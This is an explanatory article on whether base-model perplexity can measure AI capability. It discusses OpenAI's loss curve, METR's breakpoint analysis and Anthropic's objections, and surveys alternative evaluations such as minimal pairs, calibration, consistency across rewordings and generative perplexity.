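Ivanov was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Ivanov argues that if the trend carried over to the leading closed models, a limit on base-model perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He doubts that the trend would carry over reliably, particularly if a limit pushed developers to put more effort into post-training.

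### Choosing between two close models

The strong correlations come from groups of models that differ greatly, and they are much less useful for comparing two similar models. In Huang and colleagues' overall comparison, the straight-line fit missed a model's average score by about 3.1 points. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two models' errors is typically about 4.4 points (3.1 × √2), which is enough to reverse many close rankings.

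| Difference in average score that the line predicts | Chance that the ranking is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% |
| 2 points | 32% |
| 5 points | 13% |
| 10 points | 1% |

The correlation is also weaker among models with similar perplexities. If Huang and colleagues had chosen models with only a quarter of the spread in bits per character, and the errors had stayed the same size, their correlation of −0.93 would have been about −0.54. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Lourie, Hu and Cho saw no trend in scores among models with a narrow range of losses, but they did see one in another group with a wider range.

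When two models are close, the one with better perplexity can also score worse on tasks. In the pruning experiments of Ankner and colleagues, training on a selected half of the data improved the average task score but worsened perplexity on the original test set. A difference in confidence can also reverse a close ranking.

Perplexity is most useful for choosing between two closely matched base models that have the same training data and differ only in design. It may then detect a difference that a benchmark would miss, because a perplexity test can use millions of tokens. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. The developer should still train each design more than once, since two runs of the same design can differ, and should measure perplexity on text that resembles the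 intended task.

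## One held-out dataset as a measure of general capability

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on one fixed set of unpublished code from its own codebase. In the accompanying essay, Pachocki proposed that all developers track perplexity and agree on limits to AI development based partly on it. Perplexity predicts task scores best when the test text resembles the task and the models share their training data. His proposal depends on the much stronger assumption that a score on one company's code can measure general capability across models that differ in almost every way.

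### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki thinks the various techniques used in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A good compressor is also a good predictor, so perplexity measures progress in that process directly. If he is right, a developer can use perplexity to see how fast the common source of a model's abilities is improving, without a separate test for each ability.

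The held-out text must be absent from every model's training data. Models train on so much of the internet that their training data often includes public benchmark questions or close variants. According to an account by the software company Weights & Biases, this is why OpenAI used its own code as the held-out text when it developed GPT-4.5, and deliberately kept that code out of the training data. Unpublished code is very unlikely to appear in a web crawl, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect it or repeat the measurement.

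overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The chart reports log-perplexity, which is the cross-entropy in nats, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. The last column converts it to ordinary perplexity.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
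| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

These perplexities are much lower than the 8 to 20 that open models typically score on web pages, probably because OpenAI's models are stronger and code is full of brackets, keywords and repeated names. Small differences add up because they apply to every token. A model with a loss of 0.76 could compress the code into about 16% less space than GPT-4, provided both split it into the same tokens.

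Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that models improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as the loss fell. Raschka is also struck by how well the curve matches the models' perceived performance. These observations are weak evidence on their own, since almost everything about these models improved over the same four years.

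Pachocki names four weaknesses himself, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise:

- Scores are difficult to compare across companies.
- The number is detached from evaluations that someone could act on.
- It doesn't account for advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor.

The unknown entropy floor makes it hard to judge how significant a given fall in loss is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3 nats per token, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the excess loss (0.61 to 0.46). If the floor is 0.6, the same fall removed almost half of it (0.31 to 0.16). So even a perfectly measured curve can't show how much a model has left to learn from such text.

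A loss value also does not correspond to any particular ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki could connect 0.76 with new mathematics only after a model had reached it, and Du and colleagues found their loss thresholds only after training the models. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess by someone with access to the unreleased models.

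### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the curve for METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In ordinary perplexity, the decline sped up from about 2% a year to about 14%.

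The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. With only 13 models, a few points determine each line, and the later line covers less than a year.

The earlier line also fits its own period badly. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is more than three years' progress at 0.022 a year, although the two models came out only months apart. The curve then shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out. A fit that started at GPT-4 would probably give a flatter early line and a larger ratio. The curve is better described as a steep fall, a long plateau and another steep fall.

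A plateau followed by a steep fall could come from a company that neglected pretraining and then returned to it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks METR should have treated this explanation as the default. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once, and that date is close to the breakpoint. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and used computing power that it previously could not.

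Anthropic's own loss curve, published on December 4, gives this explanation some support. It also seems to fall faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may arise because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If some of the 2026 fall was catching up, 0.156 a year is a poor forecast for later years. Pachocki sees reasons for optimism about the pace and thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

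### Equal loss, different capability

The catching-up explanation addresses why the loss fell, but leaves open whether loss measures capability. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, takes up that question in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the published data and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as an assistant. When developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, capability rose a great deal but loss barely changed.

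Kaplan supports this with figures for seven models. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The losses for the four OpenAI models were measured on OpenAI's code.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
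| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points, and o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's public index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Anthropic built the index it uses here, so its scores need some checking. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic took Epoch AI's public method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but they are close where they overlap. Both indexes give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, while o3 has 149 on Anthropic's and about 147 on Epoch AI's, a difference too small to explain a gap of 22 points.

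The figures show clearly that base-model loss can't be used to rank finished systems. They are much weaker evidence against Pachocki's idea that pretraining supplies the intelligence and later techniques harness it. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were trained from the same base model, or from closely related ones, their base-model losses would be about equal regardless of later training. The comparison would then show how much reinforcement learning can improve a given base model, but not whether a better base model would have produced a more capable system.

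GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so better pretraining did not make up for the missing reasoning training. Compared with GPT-4o, which also lacked that training, its loss is 0.028 lower and it scores 10 points higher, as Pachocki would predict for two models with similar post-training. But this is only one pair, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 after GPT-4o, so other improvements could account for some of the 10 points.

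Raschka offers a way to reconcile the two positions. Pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model use it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge to a task. On this view, a low loss indicates potential, and reinforcement learning determines how much of it the model realises. A proper test would give the same post-training to base models with different losses. Ivanov's regression on open-weight models comes closest to this. In it, a better base model and a later release date were each associated with a higher score.

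According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity. This is useful for measuring the base model, because longer reasoning can't improve the score. It also means that the score doesn't capture one of the main ways in which models have become more capable.

Kaplan has two other objections to basing a limit on loss. The way a company trains its models and formats its evaluations can change the loss. Companies could also respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The past relationship between loss and capability would then be a worse guide, because more of each model's ability would come from training that loss doesn't measure. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could deliberately distort a reported score, so outsiders would have to check it.

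Even without any distortion, companies are hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so the levels of their curves aren't comparable. According to oaoage, Kaplan suggests comparing only the slopes. Slopes are safer to compare than levels, but they also depend on the text. A codebase full of near-identical files leaves models little to improve on, so loss on it will fall slowly however good the new models are. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies, which would remove this problem.

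### Acceleration at different times

If loss and capability measured nearly the same thing, they should speed up together. Between 2024 and 2026 they did not.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat at the time. The best score on the index kept rising through 2025, from 147 for o3 in April to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

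| Period | OpenAI's loss on its own code | Capability indices |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Nearly flat, apart from GPT-4.5 | Faster growth from 2024 |
| From early 2026 | Falls several times faster | No matching break |

Reinforcement learning explains the first row well enough. The second is harder to explain, because faster progress in pretraining should also have improved task scores. METR addressed this in a December 5 research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, which Techkoll describes. They think base-model loss probably does track some aspects of intelligence, but that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as thousands of tokens of reasoning. The indices let models produce as many tokens as they need, so models that get better at using them can score higher while the loss stays flat. The balance between the two abilities has varied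 across OpenAI's models over time.

This would explain the missing break if gains in the use of long outputs slowed just as pretraining sped up, leaving the total on a steady path. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in an unfinished note. If the two abilities can trade off freely, almost any pair of curves would fit, so testing the explanation requires a separate measurement of how much each model gains from longer outputs.

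The capability indices could also be wrong. They depend on which benchmarks their creators chose, and if the best models already score near the maximum on those benchmarks, the combined score will rise slowly with further progress. The loss curve might then reflect a real acceleration that doesn't appear in the indices. Either way, the loss curve can't currently substitute for the indices, because the two show progress speeding up at different times.

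### From one company's code to everything else

The disagreement could also come from the dataset itself. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but doubtful. Several features of the data could distort different parts of the curve.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary. If OpenAI did not adjust for this, the losses before and after the change are in different units. For example, if o200k split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token, and its improvement on GPT-4 would be 0.051 instead of 0.006. Part of the plateau would then be due to the change of units, and correcting for it would make the early line steeper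 and METR's ratio smaller.

The change of tokenizer could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. It also doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or the comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if all three use o200k. Measuring in bits per byte would resolve the remaining uncertainty about tokenizers, and OpenAI could calculate those figures from results it already has.

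OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. How much this matters depends on the size of the difference being measured. Suppose the gap between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, and the dataset is equivalent to only 1,000 independent tokens because neighbouring lines of code resemble each other. The standard error of the average gap would be 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016 nats. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be more than nine times the standard error, too large to attribute to chance. The gap of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would be less than twice the standard error, and the gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would be indistinguishable from chance.

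More data would reduce this kind of error but would not help if the code is unrepresentative. A small sample from one company may reflect a few engineers' habits and a few libraries. Even a small leak into the training data could have a larger effect than the 0.028 gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

The age of the code could matter too. Pachocki's figures, including the one for GPT-3.5, are for OpenAI's current main evaluation dataset. If engineers wrote the code after the older models' training cutoffs, it will refer to tools and libraries that those models never saw, and their losses will be too high. Li and colleagues measured a penalty of about 0.2 nats on later PyTorch documentation. They used much smaller models and a different kind of text, but that penalty was larger than the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76. A group of models with cutoffs later than most of the code would also seem to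 improve suddenly, which could exaggerate a break like the one METR found. The dates of the files would show how serious the problem is.

Ord's most important objection is to the choice of code. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. Raschka, who regards the curve as good news about pretraining, also expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training mix. These are real gains at predicting code, but Lourie, Hu and Cho's comparison of training collections suggests that they may not carry over to other tasks.

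Ivanov concluded that the objection doesn't matter much because his three text mixtures agreed. Their agreement is the best available evidence that code can stand for other text, and it answers part of the objection. If the share of code in training had varied enough to change the ranking of models, the mixtures should have disagreed more.

The models in Ivanov's analysis differed enormously in size, however. A much larger model usually predicts every kind of text better, so the three mixtures would agree across such a range of sizes even if the emphasis on code varied considerably. OpenAI's curve covers a single company over a period when its training mix may have changed a great deal. Ivanov's results shifted more under stronger restrictions, such as using only models from one developer, although his main estimate stayed within the margins of error. He also tested how much models improve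 each year at equal perplexity, not whether a sudden fall in loss on code comes with an equal fall on other text.

The mathematical results of the model at 0.76 show that a model with a low loss on code can be very good at something far removed from a company's codebase. They don't show how much of that skill came with the lower loss, because reinforcement learning also improved mathematical ability over the same years, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests. The model had presumably gone through it too.

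OpenAI could answer most of these objections without training anything new. It could score the same 13 base models on held-out web pages, scientific papers, books and text in languages other than English, all written after the newest model's cutoff, and publish the results in bits per byte for each source. If the losses on all of these sources turned sharply downwards in early 2026, the emphasis on code could not be the main cause, but if only the loss on code did, the curve would mostly measure progress at code.

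## Other ways to measure generalisation across domains

Scoring a model on many kinds of text shows how well it predicts each one. Someone who wants to use the model also needs to know whether its answers are right and stay right when a question is reworded. Evaluators have other tests for these things, each with its own faults.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, where only one is correct. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 English pairs, 1,000 for each of 67 points of grammar, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The majority choice of 20 human judges matched the labels on 96.4% of the pairs they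 checked.

These tests reveal weaknesses that perplexity hides, because one wrong verb ending barely changes the average loss on a long text. GPT-2, a leading model at the time, preferred the grammatical sentence in 81.5% of the pairs. It scored 99.6% on matching words like "themselves" to their nouns, but only 70.6% on the rules that allow "Which bikes is John fixing?" and forbid "Which is John fixing bikes?"

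Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why the sentences have to come in pairs. A sentence's probability depends on how often people want to express its message as well as on its grammar. Suppose that a message has probability P(m), that speakers make a slip with a small probability ε, and that K different slips are possible. Then approximately

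P(correct sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one particular slip) = P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K

The first is K/ε times the second whatever the message, because P(m) cancels, just as the entropy floor does when two models score the same text. P(m) does not cancel if the messages differ. For example, "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a good model might give the second a higher probability because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about Cordelia.

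Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, and both chose correctly on about 80% of pairs. They then pooled all the sentences and ranked them by probability, with various corrections for length and word frequency. A random grammatical sentence ranked above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So no single probability cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

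Newer benchmarks extend the method to other languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains over 128,000 pairs in 101 languages and was used to test 42 models. Scores depended strongly on a model's size and on how common the language was in its training data, and post-training sometimes lowered them. The pairs test whether verbs agree with their subjects, and the rules for this differ between languages. When a plural subject comes before the verb in Turkish, the verb is singular 84% of the time, so a pair that treated the singular as an error would penalise a model for preferring the usual form. Jumelet and colleagues used annotated text to check which kinds of agreement each language requires.

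Several other things can spoil a minimal-pair test:

- It may be too easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) notes that models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% on MultiBLiMP's European languages.
- Short word sequences may give the answer away. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a test of words such as "ever" and "any", the best predictor of 14 models' scores was how easily a model that simply counts short word sequences could solve the pairs. Evaluators should therefore report the score of such a model as a baseline.
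- The sentences may be unnatural. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little variety of structure.
- The scoring rule may decide the result. Warstadt and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) compares log probability per token. If the correct sentence has a loss of 20 nats over 8 tokens and the incorrect one 21 nats over 9, the model passes by the first rule and fails by the second (2.50 against 2.33 nats per token).

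Minimal pairs can also test knowledge other than grammar. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses pairs of correct and incorrect sums, and an evaluator could write similar pairs about law or medicine. Such pairs are harder to control, because a fact can be worded in many ways. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns of surface-form competition, where a model divides the probability of one meaning among several wordings, leaving too little for the one in the test. A good score also applies only to the contrasts tested. *TatBLiMP* (2026) presents a Tatar benchmark and warns that it doesn't measure a model's knowledge or its ability to write.

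### Calibration by domain

Errors in calibration can cancel out when an evaluator pools domains. Suppose a model answers every question with 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time on news and 70% on contracts. Over equal numbers of questions, its accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. To avoid this, the evaluator sorts the answers in each domain into bands by confidence and calculates

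calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

The result is 0.10 in each domain. The sign of the difference also matters, because only the contracts score indicates overconfidence. Perplexity on the same questions would combine this mismatch between confidence and accuracy with the model's ignorance of the answers.

Calibration error takes a lot of data to measure. With only 20 answers at 80% confidence, accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually show some error. A well-calibrated model can also be wrong often.

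### Accuracy on domains left out of training

A random split puts documents from the same sources in both the training and test data, so to test transfer, the evaluator leaves out whole sources. With labelled judgments from five courts, a developer can train a classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each court has been the test set once. This detects a model that relies on clues specific to its training sources, such as one court's standard headings.

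Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 88% on new judgments from courts in its training data and 74% on judgments from the left-out courts. Some of the 14-point difference may be because the left-out courts write judgments that are harder to classify. The developer can check by training another classifier with some of their judgments included. If its accuracy on new judgments from those courts is only 76%, about 2 of the 14 points come from the move to new courts and the other 12 from the difficulty of the material.

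A domain left out of a large language model's fine-tuning was probably still in its pretraining data. If so, testing on it measures how well the fine-tuning carries over to other domains, but can't show how the model would handle a kind of text that wasn't in its training data.

### Questions written after the training cutoff

An evaluator can rule out memorised answers by asking about events or documents that appeared after the model's training cutoff. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench use this approach and add new questions over time. Unlike perplexity on recent text, these questions don't penalise a model for failing to predict new names and phrases, as long as each question includes the facts needed to answer it.

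New questions may be harder than old ones, so a fall in accuracy needs a control. If a model scores 80% on old questions and 70% on new ones, while a model with a later training cutoff scores 82% and 79%, the new questions are probably about 3 points harder. The other 7 points of the first model's drop are the estimated effect of its earlier cutoff. This estimate assumes that the second model's training data covers both sets of questions about equally well.

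Dated questions, like dated test text, stop being useful as newer models appear, and scores on an old set are not directly comparable with scores on a new one. Question format also matters, as the fill-in-the-blank test on scientific papers showed.

### Consistency across rewordings

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at one version of each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could be right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people and involve tasks such as counting objects in a picture, sorting lists and following instructions about format. They form 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill at the same difficulty but differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

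Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right.

| Right answers out of six | Chance that four drawn answers are all right |
|---|---|
| 6 | 100% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 3 or fewer | 0% |

A family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so it is the probability of being right on all 16 attempts. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an ordinary accuracy of 96% but a family score of 33%.

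| Model | Accuracy on a single try | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. This stricter requirement widened the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 from 6.6 points to 29.4. Refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall.

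If Gemini 4 Carbon's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 49% of the time. It actually does so 80.5% of the time, which means that its mistakes cluster on particular questions. They cluster much less in particular families, since treating the four questions in a family as independent predicts a score of 77.4%, close to the actual one. In most of the families where one of the 12 best models made any mistakes, they were all on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. The models therefore usually had the skill but failed on a particular version of the question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version.

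Perplexity on a fixed text can't detect this, because it scores one wording once. But the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so only some of the results bear on text. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

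Strict scoring also requires very clean questions, because one ambiguous question can ruin a family's score. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy, after an audit for ambiguity, wrong answers and variants that changed the task. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revises existing benchmarks for the same reason, and proposes judging a model by the hardest one on which it scores 100%. Under any scoring rule, evaluators should require answers to be correct as well as consistent, because a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent.

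### Worst-domain scores

An average over domains can favour a model with a serious weakness in one of them. Ranking models by their worst score instead can reverse the order, as two models in Kelly and colleagues' results show. The figures are family scores by type of question.

| Type of question | Families | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and algorithms | 40 | 93.3% | 85.3% |
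| Reasoning and language | 18 | 83.7% | 78.1% |
| Spatial and positional | 27 | 62.4% | 56.8% |
| Vision | 51 | 47.9% | 55.7% |
| All | 136 | 68.9% | 67.6% |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen is slightly ahead overall and better on three of the four question types, but its worst score is 7.8 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Someone who doesn't know which type will come up might prefer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

That preference would rest on weak evidence, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two vision scores overlap (35% to 61% and 42% to 69%). The lowest score across domains is also biased downwards. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten domains of 100 questions, its lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 74% by chance alone. Splitting the data into more and smaller domains lowers that score further. An evaluator can avoid the bias by using half the questions to identify the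 worst domain and the other half to measure accuracy there.

### Matching the statistics of human text

An evaluator can compare text that a model generates with human writing, instead of scoring the model on human text. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, trained several models on English Wikipedia, generated a million texts from each, and compared them with a million real ones. For properties such as text length and the share of very common words ("that", "so"), they measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the generated and real texts. For example, if 40% of the generated texts and 30% of the real ones have fewer than 100 words, and no other length gives a larger difference, the gap is 0.10.

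| Model | Perplexity on held-out text | Distance, length | Distance, common words | Distance, numbers and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23.5 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.081 |
| Convolutional network | 49.0 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.069 |
| LSTM (an older design) | 49.3 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

The LSTM had the worst perplexity but the closest match on all three properties. The Transformers did better on how vocabulary grows with text length, though their long texts were also less varied than human ones. This lack of variety matters to readers, but perplexity on human text doesn't show it.

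The results depend on how the evaluator samples text from the model. These figures are for plain random sampling. With beam sampling, which keeps only the most probable of several continuations, the Transformer's distance on length rose from 0.031 to 0.481.

Generated text can also match surface statistics without making sense. Zipf's law describes how quickly word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarer ones. The generated text that followed this law most closely came from a model that looked only at the two preceding words, and Meister and Cotterell judged this text the worst. They recommend comparing generated text with real text instead of a theoretical law. Testing generalisation to a new domain requires real text from that domain.

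### Scoring one model's output with another model's perplexity

A common shortcut is to measure the perplexity of a model's output under a second model, usually GPT-2 Large. This generative perplexity is the standard score for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability that such a model gives to a text is hard to calculate, so ordinary perplexity isn't available.

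Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that the two scores measure different things. On human text, cross-entropy is the entropy floor plus the excess loss, and the floor is the same for every model. Generative perplexity reverses the roles. For a generator G and a scorer R,

cross-entropy of G's output under R = entropy of G + KL divergence of R from G

The entropy of G measures how varied its output is, so it differs between generators. The score improves when the distribution of the output gets closer to the scorer's probabilities, but also when the output becomes less varied. A generator that always writes the scorer's most probable text gets the best possible score. Suppose only three texts exist and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator that matches these probabilities has an average loss of 1.03 nats per text, but one that always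 writes the first text has a loss of 0.69.

To test whether this matters in practice, Franca and Tong built generators that need no training and produce nonsense. One repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. The researchers compared it with trained models on web text.

| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Variety within a text (entropy in nats) | Similarity between texts (0 to 1) |
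|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.05 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion model) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.55 |
| List of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.00 |
| Plaid (diffusion model) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.05 |

The token list beat every trained model except CoBit-M. On a collection of short news texts, a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, while the real texts scored 56.9 (lower is better).

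The usual safeguard is to also report the variety of tokens within each text, as *Generative Frontiers* (2026) recommends. This detects a model that repeats one phrase, but it misses the 400-token list, where every text is the same but contains many different tokens. Trained models can also produce more uniform text as their generative perplexity improves. This happened to CoBit-M as the researchers gave it more computing steps to write each text, and its output also became less like real web pages.

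Franca and Tong propose replacing the single score with a group of measures. Some of them compare a whole collection of generated texts with real ones, and these rejected all four nonsense generators. One measure fits a compressor to real text and another to the generated text, then counts the extra bits per byte that each needs for the other's text. A high count for the compressor fitted to generated text means the model has missed part of the variety of human writing, while a high count for the one fitted to real text means the model writes things that people don't. For ELF-M, another diffusion model, the counts were 0.181 and 0.050 respectively, which suggests realistic output with too narrow a range. The compressor looks back at most two and a half bytes, so it can't detect a contradiction between paragraphs.

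The other part of the proposal is a ranking by a large language model that compares pairs of texts, reported with two measures of variety, one within texts and one between them. The measures of variety are essential because a judge that rates one text at a time has the same weakness as the scorer. A generator could get the best possible rating by always writing the one text that the judge rates highest.

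### Human and model judges

Human judges can assess qualities that no formula captures, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models instead. Franca and Tong checked their model judges against nine people, who made 300 comparisons of 35-word openings. The best model judge had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the people. The people also rated text from two diffusion models above real web text, so a study this small, with such short extracts, can support only a rough ordering.

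Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a much worse match between model and human ratings of short stories. People and a model judge rated 100 human stories and 100 AI stories on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them. The people rated the two groups about equally for creativity (3.16 and 3.27 out of 5). The model gave every AI story the maximum for creativity and rated AI stories significantly higher than human ones on all 11 qualities. Even among the human stories, its ratings for surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01). Perplexity was no better as a substitute for human ratings, since its strongest correlation with any of them was −0.23.

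Model judges are more reliable on narrower questions. Macocco and colleagues measured agreement between a model judge and people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.86 on whether a text was free of toxic language, 0.78 on whether it was about a given topic, and 0.46 on whether it followed an instruction. The model gave full marks to answers that just restated the prompt, but people didn't. An evaluator should therefore check a model judge against people separately for each criterion, using text from the domain in question.

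### An evaluation plan for court judgments

Suppose a law firm wants to use a general model to answer questions about new court judgments, with the full judgment included in the prompt. It collects judgments from four courts, all published after the model's training cutoff. It uses some judgments from three of the courts to develop its prompts, and keeps the fourth court, an immigration tribunal, entirely for testing. All the figures below are invented. The firm starts with the tests that take the least work, which can find problems early, and ends with those that need the most time from its lawyers.

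1. **Prediction.** The firm measures bits per byte on the judgments and on news articles from the same months, for the general model and for a reference model trained on legal text. The general model scores 0.50 on judgments and 0.60 on news, and the legal model scores 0.42 and 0.64. The general model's lower figure on judgments may only reflect their repeated formulas. Trailing the legal model by 0.08 on judgments while leading it by 0.04 on news does suggest that it misses patterns specific to legal text. The firm then checks which words account for the loss. If they are mostly citations of other cases, the weakness may not matter for questions about the judgment in the prompt. Neither a good nor a bad result here would show how accurately the model answers questions.

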